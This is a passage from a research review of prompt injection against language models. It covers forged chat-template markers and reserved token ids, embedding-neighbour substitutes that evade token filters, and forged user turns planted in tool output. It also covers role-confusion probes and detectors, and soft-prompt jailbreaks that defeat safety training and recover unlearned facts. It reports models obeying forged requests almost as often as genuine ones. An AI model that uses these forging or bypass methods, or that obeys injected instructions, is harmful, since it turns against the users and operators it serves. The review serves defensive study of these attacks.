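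The small gap of 8 points in Qwen3-8B was less stable. One of the new blocks succeeded about 94% of the time with or without reserved ids, while the other had a gap of 19 points. With the original block, the larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18 points. The 8-point gap is therefore a result for one forged block in one model and should not be generalized to the Qwen family.

InjecAgent ends after the model's next tool call. AgentDojo, a second benchmark, runs whole multi-step tasks and checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. On AgentDojo, the gap averaged 10 points in Qwen3-8B and 7 in Qwen3-32B. Gaps are smaller there partly because the attack works less often to begin with. On banking tasks in Llama-3.1, for example, success fell from 22.5% to 6.7%, a drop of only 16 points but a reduction of about 70% in successful attacks.

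### Measurements with no room to fall

An earlier experiment with Phantom, an automated system for forging chat templates, had suggested that the token ids hardly mattered. Splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability that Qwen3-8B would make the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. The Phantom paper concluded that the attack depended more on tag-like structure in the text than on particular tokens.

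In Zhan and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B, the same split reduced the attacker's success by 54 points compared with a control that had the same number of tokens. To explain the disagreement, they repeated the earlier kind of measurement. They wrote the beginning of a tool call for the model and measured the probability it gave to the attacker's tool. In Qwen3-8B, this probability was above 99% in every case they examined, and splitting the markers lowered the average only from 99.998% to 99.860%. In Llama-3.1, the same measurement fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

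So the earlier result was real, but it came from a measure that could barely vary. Starting the tool call for the model leaves it only the choice of which tool to name, which also hides an important possibility, that the model would have made no call at all.

Newer models show a different ceiling. Yang and colleagues placed their attacks in the user's message during simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive. The planted instruction told the model to reply with a certain string. They compared the instruction alone, the instruction preceded by forged markers encoded as ordinary text, and the instruction preceded by the same markers encoded as reserved ids.

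When the system message described only the task, these versions succeeded 62.4%, 92.8% and 99.9% of the time, averaged over five models. The markers' appearance added 30 points to the success rate, and their ids added only 7. In Llama-3.1-8B, where Zhan and colleagues had found gaps above 50 points, the ids added just 0.3 points because the text version already succeeded 99.7% of the time.

Yang and colleagues then warned the models in the system message that the user's text was data and that they should ignore any instructions in it. This changed the results for some models.

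| Model, with the warning | Bare instruction | Markers as text | Markers as reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

For Llama-3.1 and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all the bare instructions but almost none of the attacks with reserved ids, so the ids raised attack success by 48 and 76 points. The warning did nothing for GPT-OSS-20B, which followed every version of the attack, so removing the ids couldn't help. This may explain much of the disagreement between studies about how much ids matter. They have a large effect when they defeat some other defence, but little when the model would follow the planted text anyway.

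Removing reserved ids can also help an attacker. Without the warning, attacks that forged a system message succeeded 46.9% of the time with reserved ids and 68.0% without them. In Llama-3.1, the rate rose from 26% to 91%. The forged text no longer closed the user's turn, so the planted instruction stayed inside the message the model was about to answer.

### How training and reasoning change the gap

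A marker's vector has no special effect until training gives it one. To find the source of this effect, Zhan and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. Base models do not reliably end their turns, so the researchers could not count tool calls and instead compared logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. They subtracted the user's tool's logit from the attacker's tool's logit and measured how much higher the result was with reserved ids than with ordinary pieces.

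| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

Two of the three base models favoured the ordinary pieces, and none clearly favoured the reserved ids. Instruction tuning shifted all three towards the reserved ids. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to chat training, which places these markers only at genuine boundaries, so their vectors become a reliable sign that a new message has started. The model is then more likely to treat a forged marker with the same vector as genuine.

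The direction of the change supports this explanation better than its size does. Seed-OSS has one of the largest attack-success gaps, at about 59 points, but its logit advantage is only 0.33. A small logit difference can decide many close cases in one model and hardly any in another, and the logits describe only the choice between two tools.

Reasoning explains much of why Qwen3-8B looked like an exception. By default, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, but a setting in its chat template turns this off. Zhan and colleagues ran the direct-harm cases with reasoning on and off.

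| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved ids | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| Matched control | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary pieces | 74.7% | 35.7% |
| Gap | 8.8 points | 49.8 points |

Without reasoning, attacks with reserved ids worked just as well, but attacks with ordinary pieces lost more than half their successes, mainly because Qwen3-8B made no tool call in 64% of cases, up from 25%. The model therefore responds to the reserved vectors much as the other models do. When those vectors are missing, reasoning usually lets it infer from the characters that a new message seems to have begun, and it then follows the instruction anyway.

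The same change roughly doubled the gap in Qwen3-32B, from 18 to 35 points. In GLM-4.5 it moved the gap by only 2 to 4 points, but the attack with ordinary pieces was already down to about 12% and could not fall much further.

Edelman and colleagues argue that a model can do well in training with rules that don't rely on control tokens, such as guessing who is speaking from the style of the text. Removing the ids therefore may not force the model back to the correct boundaries.

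### Putting a different vector in the same place

Splitting a marker removes both its id and its vector. To find out which one matters, Zhan and colleagues kept every token in place and replaced only the vector at each forged marker. They tried three replacements on all 510 direct-harm cases: the vector of a different control token, the vector of the nearest ordinary token by cosine similarity, and the average vector of the ordinary tokens the marker splits into.

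| Vector at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Another control token's | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| The average of the marker's pieces | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| None: marker in ordinary pieces | 78.2% | 39.8% |

The Llama-3.1 result most clearly supports the claim, in this experiment, that permitted inputs can have the same effect as forbidden ones. An ordinary token's vector fully restored the attack. Putting that token in the prompt would have given the model exactly the same input, so a filter that blocked every reserved id would not have stopped it.

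Averaging the vectors of the pieces that exactly spell the marker recovered only about a third of the lost success in Llama-3.1, because the model hasn't learned to treat that average as a boundary. In both models, another control token's vector worked almost as well as the original, even though that token normally has a different function. The models may respond to something control tokens share, such as a direction in the embedding space, but the swaps don't show what it is.

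For Qwen3-8B, the swaps are much harder to interpret. Neither ordinary vector restored the attack, but only 6 points separated the reserved ids from the ordinary pieces, so there was little to restore. Reasoning was on, so the model could recover the attack from the text whatever vector it received. With reasoning off, the gap would have been about 50 points, and the same swaps could have been much more conclusive.

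In Llama-3.1, Zhan and colleagues tried the nearest ordinary token but did not compare it with one chosen at random. If a random token worked equally well, that would mean Llama-3.1 works with many different vectors at that position, and that the nearest token's closeness did not matter.

In another of their experiments, closeness to the reserved token's vector helped the attacker in some comparisons but did not reliably predict how the alternatives would rank. A marker can be split into ordinary tokens in many ways, with 90 possible splits for one marker in Qwen3-8B. For each marker, Zhan and colleagues found the split whose average vector was closest to the reserved one by cosine similarity, and the farthest split with the same number of tokens. Choosing the closer split gained the attacker 12 points in Qwen3-8B and 17 in Qwen3-32B, but nothing in Llama-3.1. Putting back the reserved id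 gained 43 points in Qwen3-8B, 18 in Qwen3-32B and 47 in Llama-3.1. The tokenizer's usual split also beat both of the selected ones, even though its cosine similarity in Qwen3-8B lay between theirs.

### An attacker who searches for substitutes

The swaps don't show whether an attacker could get the same effect with text that a tokenizer will accept. MetaBreak, an October 2025 paper on an attack of the same name, had already reported that removing control tokens protected models less than expected, because ordinary tokens with similar embeddings could replace them.

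Zhan and colleagues tested this against a defence that encoded every forged marker as ordinary pieces. They first tried six simple misspellings, chosen in advance. They then let the attacker choose from 115 to 133 alternatives per model, including embedding neighbours. They picked the best alternative on one set of cases and measured it on a separate set. The last column below shows the share of the attack's lost success that this search recovered, measured from the best simple misspelling.

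| Model, direct harm | No defence | Best simple misspelling | Best after search | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% | 87% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% | 96% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% | 76% |

If the evaluation had tested only simple misspellings, the defence would have seemed to stop about half of all attacks in three models. After the search, it lowered the attack success rate by between 2 and 12 points in those models and by 5 in Qwen3-8B, because the attacker could succeed without the forbidden ids or the forbidden characters.

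The best substitutes in Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS were embedding neighbours, which looked nothing like markers. In Llama-3.1, versions that altered the marker's characters succeeded 50% to 59% of the time on the first set of cases, while the best neighbour later achieved 92%. A filter that rejects anything resembling a marker would miss such a neighbour because it is part of ordinary text. In Qwen3-8B, the best substitute was a slight misspelling, as expected from a model that relies so heavily on the marker's appearance.

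This is good evidence for the fourth premise, that someone can find substitutes and deliver them, at least when the model's weights are public. Ranking tokens by embedding distance requires the embedding table, and comparing more than a hundred candidates requires many attempts. The experiment covered open models that an operator runs on its own servers. A company that keeps its weights private and watches for repeated attacks would make the search harder, although substitutes found in one model might still work in another.

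The search also shows that sending a substitute as text can be less exact than swapping a vector. In Llama-3.1, the nearest ordinary vector restored the full 98%, while the best substitute sent as text reached 92%. The two figures came from different cases, and the best substitute was not the nearest neighbour. Ordinary text can also merge with the characters beside it, so a string that makes one token on its own may be tokenized differently inside a message.

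### How near is the nearest token?

In Qwen3-8B, Zhan and colleagues compared one marker with all 151,643 ordinary tokens and found that the highest cosine similarity was 0.070, an angle of about 86 degrees. We can judge whether even this slight similarity is meaningful by calculating how close the best match would be if all the vectors pointed in random directions.

Rotate the axes so that the marker's vector lies along the first one, and scale a random vector to length 1. The cosine between them is now just the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square must average $1/d$. The coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is 0. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the model, gives $d$ as 4,096 in the model's configuration file. The standard deviation of the cosine, which measures its typical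 distance from 0, is therefore

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}}=\frac{1}{64}\approx0.0156.$$

A cosine of 0.070 is about 4.5 standard deviations above 0, which would be very unlikely for a single random vector. But the marker was compared with 151,643 vectors, and the most extreme of that many random values is usually far from the average.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles between random vectors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, as the number of dimensions grows. The match is already close with five dimensions, so it should be excellent with 4,096. For $N$ independent values from a normal distribution with average 0, a standard approximation to the expected maximum is

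$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln N}-\frac{\ln\ln N+\ln 4\pi-2\gamma}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}}\right),\qquad \gamma\approx0.577.$$

With $N=151{,}643$, the first term in the brackets is 4.88 and the second is 0.39, which leaves 4.49. Multiplying by 0.0156 gives

$$4.49\times0.0156\approx0.070.$$

Zhan and colleagues measured the same nearest-neighbour cosine that random vectors would be expected to produce. Random vectors would produce a neighbour at least that close about 43% of the time, so the size of the vocabulary is enough to explain the measured value.

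They also report that a cosine of 0.059 is higher than the marker's cosine with 99.99% of ordinary tokens. This fits the same pattern, because the cutoff for the top 0.01% would be 0.058 for random vectors. The closest pair among 151,643 random vectors would be expected to have a cosine of about 0.10, according to a formula derived by Cai and colleagues, so even in a table with no structure, some pair of tokens would be closer together than this marker and its nearest neighbour.

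Trained embeddings are not random, and related words often have similar vectors. The calculation uses random vectors only as a baseline for one marker, and this marker's best match does not exceed that baseline.

In the Qwen3-8B swap, Zhan and colleagues replaced the marker's vector with one that was unrelated to it, as far as cosine similarity can show. The replacement failed to restore the attack, but we can't infer from this whether a truly close vector would work, because the vocabulary did not contain one. An operator who banned this marker's nearest neighbours would be removing more or less arbitrary tokens from users' text and could expect little protection.

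An ordinary token might still have the marker's effect, even if the cosine similarity between their vectors is low. Cosine similarity combines thousands of directions into one number, while the model may detect a boundary using only a few of them. Suppose the marker's vector and a substitute's both have length 1, and the model detects boundaries using a single direction, in which each vector has a component of 0.1. If the remaining parts of the two vectors are at right angles, their cosine is $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, well within the range expected by chance, but the part of the model that detects boundaries would respond to them identically.

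The argument against token filters requires only this weaker kind of match. Its third premise is that a model treats some permitted inputs like forbidden ones, and the results for Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS support that whether or not the substitutes are close to the markers. The explanation that the substitutes work because they are close loses support. In all three models, the most successful neighbour was several places down the ranking, which is also hard to explain by closeness alone. It would help to compare the cosine similarities of the neighbours that worked with this random baseline, and to measure the success rate of ordinary tokens picked at random and put in the same positions.

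## How models infer who is speaking from ordinary text

Zhan and colleagues simulated an attacker who had to search for ordinary tokens that would work in place of control tokens. Such a search is often unnecessary, because the wording, subject and layout of a message also indicate who wrote it. A model that relies on these clues can treat a stranger's text as the user's even if every control token in the sequence is genuine.

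### Why training need not teach the correct rule

The correct rule is to identify the speaker from genuine control tokens alone. Edelman and colleagues show that a model won't necessarily learn this rule in training, because other rules give the same answers when nobody is forging anything.

For example, the model could go by content. Users mostly write short requests, while tools mostly return data. If $D_u(x)$ and $D_t(x)$ are the frequencies of a token $x$ in user and tool messages, the token provides evidence worth

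$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)},$$

which is positive for tokens that are more common in user messages. Adding up these scores combines the evidence. Ten independent tokens that are each three times as common in user messages favour the user by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to one, without any help from control tokens.

The model could also go by layout, and accept anything that looks like the start of a message. To compare this with the correct rule, Edelman and colleagues designed a two-layer network that can follow either. When the network looks for the speaker, it gives each position $j$ a score that includes

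$$\beta\,\big(n_j+s_j^{\text{real}}+\eta\,s_j^{\text{fake}}\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive weight, and $n_j$ is 1 if the token is a role word such as "user". One $s$ term is close to 1 if a genuine start marker comes just before the token, and the other is close to 1 if an imitation does. The number $\eta$ sets how much an imitation counts. The network follows the correct rule at $\eta=0$ and treats imitation markers as genuine at $\eta=1$.

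If no training conversation contains an imitation marker, $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is always zero, so $\eta$ doesn't affect the output or the training error. Training therefore never pushes the network towards the correct rule. Ordinary conversations can't determine which rule a model learns, and this argument doesn't show which one a real model learns.

Fine-tuned models learn such shortcuts. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained Llama-3-8B to follow the system message and treat the user's text purely as data. The model seemed to learn this, but its answers barely changed when they swapped the contents of the two messages. It had learned to obey certain kinds of task, whichever message they were in. Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed this, but they then found that the model gave extra weight to whatever came nearest the start of the text.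 On one test, putting a few harmless sentences before the main system instruction cut performance from 100% to below 50%. More training examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect each fix to leave other shortcuts in place.

### Forged turns in tool output

A forged turn boundary can change which instruction a model follows. In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four older open models two questions in one message. The models slightly favoured the first question, but when an extra user marker was placed between the questions, they almost always answered only the second.

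In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) used this dependence on boundaries to attack agents. They planted an instruction in a tool's output and wrapped it in forged system and user messages, written in the target model's own chat template. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, the average attack success rate across six open models rose from 5.2% with plain text to 32.1%. In GPT-oss-120b it rose from 0.3% to 51.4%. Templates borrowed from other models also worked, and worked better the more they resembled the target's own. But Chang and colleagues changed the text and the token ids together, so their result doesn't show how much the reserved ids contributed.

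Edelman and colleagues removed the reserved ids from the attack. Their forged markers reached the model as ordinary tokens, as they would after a re-encoding filter. The planted text imitated the model's reply to the tool result, then a new request from the user, then another tool call and its result. Because the planted text ended with a tool result, the genuine marker that closed the tool's output fit the forged conversation.

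A model may refuse a harmful task whoever asks for it, so Edelman and colleagues also had the real user request each task. They divided the success rate of the forged requests by that of the genuine ones. They tested each model on over a hundred random pairs of user and attacker tasks, all from AgentDojo's workspace suite.

| Model | Genuine requests followed | Forged requests followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
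| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

The ratio above 100% is within the margin of error. A model can have a high ratio without carrying out most attacks. Claude Opus 5 followed fewer than a third of the forged requests, but it followed genuine requests for the same tasks no more often. Its reluctance to do the tasks protected it, since it gave no sign of distinguishing the forged user from the real one.

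These attackers could insert any characters. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to YAML, a text format that escapes some characters. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 87%, but the attack failed against Claude Opus 5. When Edelman and colleagues switched the results to JSON, another common format, and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks in the attack, the ratios were 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Claude Opus 5. The format of tool output can therefore stop a particular attack, but similar attacks can still work.

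AgentDojo's attacker tasks are often plainly malicious, which gives a model another reason to refuse. Edelman and colleagues therefore built a simpler test with 24 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, bank accounts and climate control, and drew both the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool. The forged request succeeded every time against GPT-5.4 and both Claude Opus models, and at least 98% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded least often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, although that model had shown almost no resistance on AgentDojo.

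This is stronger evidence against token filters than a successful search through an embedding table, because the attacker needed neither access to the weights nor a token with a suitable vector. Removing every reserved id from the tool's output failed even before the attacker tried to adapt.

### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside the models. They use "role confusion" to mean that a model attributes text to the wrong source. To measure it, they trained linear probes, classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal vector.

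A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn to recognise a user's style instead of the model's representation of the user. Ye and colleagues avoided this by placing the same passages of web text inside the markers for each of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its final answer. Only the markers differed, so the probe had to learn their effect on the model's vectors.

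Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to messages from 200 real conversations. When they put user messages inside tool markers, the probes still gave them an average user probability of 76% to 88% across four open models. The tool probability never exceeded 20%. Since the probes had learned only from markers, this suggests that the models represent "marked as user" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way.

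The probes' readings also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues planted one command in web pages that an agent had to summarize, and varied the text around the command in 212 ways. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user probability to 70% in the group with the highest. Stating that the command came from the user was enough to raise the probability. Such statements appeared in 24% of the versions but in all of the top 5%.

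This correlation alone can't show that role confusion causes the attacks to succeed, because a statement of this kind might separately increase both role confusion and the attack's success rate. Ye and colleagues tested the cause more directly by adding text in the style of a model's own written reasoning to harmful requests. The attack succeeded 60% of the time across six models that had complied with at most 4% of the same requests without it. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model rewrote the added text to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell from 61% to 10%, and the average probability that the text was the model's own reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. The rewriting may have changed more than style, but the argument's content can't easily explain such a large drop.

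Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between roles disappear inside the model, but other experiments suggest a less uniform result. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied only how each instruction was delivered. When two instructions shared a message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, compared with only 23% to 63% when the instructions were in separate messages. Qwen 3 models tended to follow the later message, while gpt-oss models tended to follow the developer's.

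Their more surprising finding is that a real role can influence a model less than a written description of that role. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, an operator's policy prevailed less often when it was in the real system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model and reasoning setting tested.

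A model may also represent a conflict internally and still follow the wrong party. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system message in only 10% of cases where it conflicted with the user, but they could still read a signal about how the conflict was resolved from the model's vectors. Better role recognition may be necessary for obeying the right source, but it is not always enough.

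### Separating content from structure

The forged conversations combined a user's style with an imitation of the template. To test the two separately, Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation, quoted a few words from it and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. In one version, they pasted several genuine messages into a single message without any markers, so the content suggested the wrong speaker. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, which gave no clue about the speaker, and added imitation markers. They tried several styles of marker on each model and reported the most effective one.

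Misleading content almost never caused Gemini 3.6 Flash to misidentify the speaker, but fake structure did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. The results depended on the exact wording of the question, so they don't support a precise ranking of models, but they help explain why an attack that combines both kinds of clue works so widely.

Edelman and colleagues then trained a tiny transformer to see how a model might come to rely on one kind of clue. In its artificial language, users and tools drew their words from different distributions, and the correct response depended on which of them had just spoken. The first of three training stages used mostly unmarked text, with imitation markers in 10% of the conversations. The second used genuine control tokens. In the third, half of the conversations had some messages containing words typical of the wrong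 speaker, and the network had to respond according to the actual speaker.

After the second stage, misleading content caused errors but fake structure did not. The third stage reversed this. The network learned to look for role words at the start of a message, but did not learn to distinguish genuine start markers from imitations. Attacks that combined both clues worked after either stage. The same pattern appears in the decisions that each rule would produce:

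| Rule | Misleading content | Fake structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Wrong speaker | Right speaker | Wrong speaker |
| Trust any start marker | Right speaker | Wrong speaker | Wrong speaker |
| Trust only genuine markers | Right speaker | Right speaker | Right speaker |

Because a two-layer network with an artificial vocabulary is very different from a commercial model, Edelman and colleagues tested the idea again on Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned one copy against misleading content and another against imitation markers, then tested both on forgeries kept out of training. The table gives the share of correct answers about who was speaking.

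| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Each copy became fully resistant to new examples of the kind of attack it had trained on. The copy trained against imitation markers even resisted markers in Qwen's own format, which its training had left out. But almost none of this resistance carried over to the other kind of attack. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may overcome these forgeries through training on both kinds, but they worry that such training may again leave an untested shortcut.

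### Why removing reserved ids helped in another study

Removing reserved ids sharply weakened the attacks that Zhan and colleagues ran on three of four open model families, yet Edelman and colleagues found that forged requests without any reserved ids work nearly as well as genuine ones. These results seem to conflict partly because the two groups measured different things. Zhan and colleagues measured how much the ids add to an attack, while Edelman and colleagues measured how much of the user's influence an attacker can get without them. A much weaker attack can still be a serious risk. Llama-3.1, for example, followed 40% of the planted instructions even after the ids were removed.

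The two groups also forged different messages. Zhan and colleagues mainly forged a system message, but one of their alternative versions was closer to that of Edelman and colleagues, with a short model reply followed by a user request. This was the version that worked equally well against Qwen3-8B with or without reserved ids. In GLM-4.5, changing the forged role from system to user raised the success rate without reserved ids from 11% to 36%. But in Llama-3.1, the version with the short reply succeeded only 45% of the time without reserved ids and 100% with them, so differences in the forged text do not explain that gap.

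The choice of models may explain more, but the two main comparisons had no model in common. Zhan and colleagues needed open models so that they could control the token ids. Edelman and colleagues tested commercial services that accept only text, so outsiders can't send a reserved id to measure how much it would add. More capable models may be better at working out a conversation's structure from its text. Zhan and colleagues' results only partly fit this idea. Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B recover the forged boundary, but the larger Qwen3-32B depended more on reserved ids than Qwen3-8B did.

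The success measures also make the absolute figures hard to compare. Zhan and colleagues did not divide their rates by how often each model would do the same task for a real user, so a low rate on AgentDojo might mean that the model resisted the forgery, was reluctant to do the task or couldn't complete it. To settle the disagreement, someone would need to run the more elaborate forged conversation on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, with and without reserved ids, and compare both versions with genuine requests.

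### Detecting a mistaken role

The software that runs a model can always identify which messages came from a tool. If it could also detect which speaker the model attributes the text to, it could flag any mismatch. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who was speaking. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed part of the tool's output in every successful forgery tested and in none of the clean conversations. But an attacker could add a sentence telling the model how to answer, which cut detection to 0% in Gemma and 25% in Qwen.

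They next trained linear probes on the model's vectors at each token to predict whether that token belonged to a tool's output. Ye and colleagues had left open whether role probes could detect attacks. Edelman and colleagues changed the training data from single messages to whole conversations, in which real templates surrounded messages of random tokens.

Random tokens probably work because they remove shortcuts that a probe might learn. In real conversations, a probe could identify tool output from brackets and numbers, whatever role the model assigned to it. Random messages look alike in every role, so the probe has to use what the model derives from the template. The probe can then detect forged text if that text pushes the model's vectors towards the ones the model uses for a genuine user. The results suggest that this happens, but Edelman and colleagues did not establish why random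 text worked better than ordinary text.

Each tool message's score was that of its single most suspicious token, so an attacker could not lower the score by adding harmless text. The probes detected more than 99% of the successful forgeries without flagging any of the 2,156 clean runs and conversations in the test. They also detected every forgery that contained the extra sentence. They outperformed both the best of more than a hundred probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues and classifiers trained on actual injections.

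Even with no false alarms in 2,156 independent cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.14%, or 1,400 in a million conversations, by the usual 95% limit of three divided by the number of cases. The detection rate counts only injections that succeeded at least once in eight attempts. This is reasonable for a defence, since a failed attack does less harm, but it makes the rate hard to compare with those of detectors that try to find every injection. The tests also did not include an attacker who searched for text that would mislead the model while keeping the probe's score low.

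The probes can't detect an injection that gets a model to obey a tool's output if the model doesn't mistake that output for the user's words. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested a broader set of 2,000 injections on each of two open models, using an adapted version of Ye and colleagues' probe that looked for text resembling a system message. They measured how often a random injection scored higher than a random harmless input; guessing would give 50%. The rate was 71% on Qwen3.6-35B and 77% on Gemma-4-26B, or 82% and 80% when counting only attacks that succeeded. A detector that measured how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's instruction reached 95% and 89% on the successful attacks.

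## Soft prompts: inputs that match no token

A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that enters the network alongside the embeddings of ordinary text. These vectors need not match any row of the embedding table, so an operator can't search for a soft prompt in logged tokens, as they could for a forged turn. Engineers use soft prompts to adapt a model to a new task using few resources. Attackers can use them too, but only if they can pass vectors to the model, which most users cannot do.

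### Tuning vectors instead of words

Training normally adjusts the numbers inside a network. In prompt tuning, an engineer freezes those numbers and adjusts only a few vectors placed next to the input. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) notes that this often works as well as retraining the whole model.

For example, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tuned prompts that made GPT-2 Large label film reviews as positive or negative. The model has 774 million adjustable numbers, and each of its embeddings has 1,280. With a prompt of 14 vectors, the engineer adjusts 17,920 numbers and leaves the 774 million alone. If $x$ is a review and $y$ its correct label, the aim is to find

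$$p^*=\arg\min_{p\in\mathbb{R}^{L\times d}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log M(y\mid p,x)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $L$ is its number of vectors, $d$ is the length of each vector, and $M(y\mid p,x)$ is the probability the frozen model gives to the correct label. The expression in brackets is the loss. It is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 0.11 when it is 90%. The training program calculates how a tiny change to each number in the prompt would affect the loss, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower it. After 2,000 such steps, GPT-2 labelled 92.4% of reviews correctly.

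A token filter has nothing to remove from a soft prompt, because the prompt's vectors have no written form or token ids and enter the network after the embedding lookup. Even if an operator deleted every control token from the vocabulary, the network could still process the same vectors.

Soft prompts can also do things that no ordinary prompt of the same length can. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated random strings and tuned soft prompts to make Llama models write them. One vector was enough to produce a string of 150 characters, and ten were enough to produce more than 400.

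A single ordinary token could not do this for an arbitrary string. Each character was one of 94, so it carried $\log_2 94\approx6.6$ bits of information, and 150 characters carried about 980. Choosing one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 supplies only 17 bits, enough to specify fewer than three random characters. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold about 65,000 bits.

A soft prompt can store only a limited amount. Meyer and colleagues proved that the number of question-and-answer pairs a prompt can make a transformer reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. If the vectors also have a maximum size, that number has a fixed limit, however long the prompt is.

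### Safety training and supposedly forgotten facts

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested whether soft prompts could overcome safety training in four open-weight models. When they tuned a separate prompt for each harmful request, every model stopped refusing at least 99.4% of the requests. This figure counts a request as a success if any attempt during tuning worked. With a single attempt per request, the success rate for Llama 2 was 68.5%.

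A prompt tuned on a quarter of the requests also worked on most of the others. For Llama 2, it succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% when the researchers retrained the model to stop refusing. But they judged success mainly by the absence of refusal phrases and did not check whether the answers were correct, so a fluent but useless reply could count as a success.

Later work that judged the content of the answers found lower but still high success rates. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) reports that soft prompts succeeded on 58% to 100% of harmful requests across six open-weight models, averaging 81%, compared with 48% with no attack. Defenders can also adjust a prompt's vectors. The method in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) does this to make a model's answers safer without changing the text that a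 person sees.

Schwinn and colleagues also tried to recover facts from models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. One was a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model correctly answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books, and the unlearned version answered 3.6%. With soft prompts, the unlearned version answered 30.9% of them correctly at least once.

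That comparison makes the recovery look more complete than it was, because the original model had only one try at each question. The 30.9% also includes answers that the researchers decoded from the network's intermediate layers. When they counted only the model's normal output, the best soft prompt reached 25.5%. Sampling 100 answers to each question without a soft prompt reached 27.8%, so repeated sampling alone could recover much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

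Chen, Xu and colleagues questioned whether soft prompts can test unlearning. They tested Llama models on facts about invented authors. Some models had never seen the facts, some had learned them, and some had learned and then unlearned them by one of seven methods. A soft prompt could make even a model that had never learned a fact state it. In Llama 2, producing the facts took an average of about three vectors for each kind of model, with no statistically significant differences between them.

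This objection applies less strongly to the Harry Potter result. Chen, Xu and colleagues tuned each prompt to produce the answer itself, so the prompt could supply the information, as it did for random strings. Schwinn and colleagues tuned theirs to produce an opening that did not contain the answer. A prompt tuned on a quarter of their questions led to correct answers on 28.6% of the others, which is hard to explain unless the model had kept some of the knowledge.

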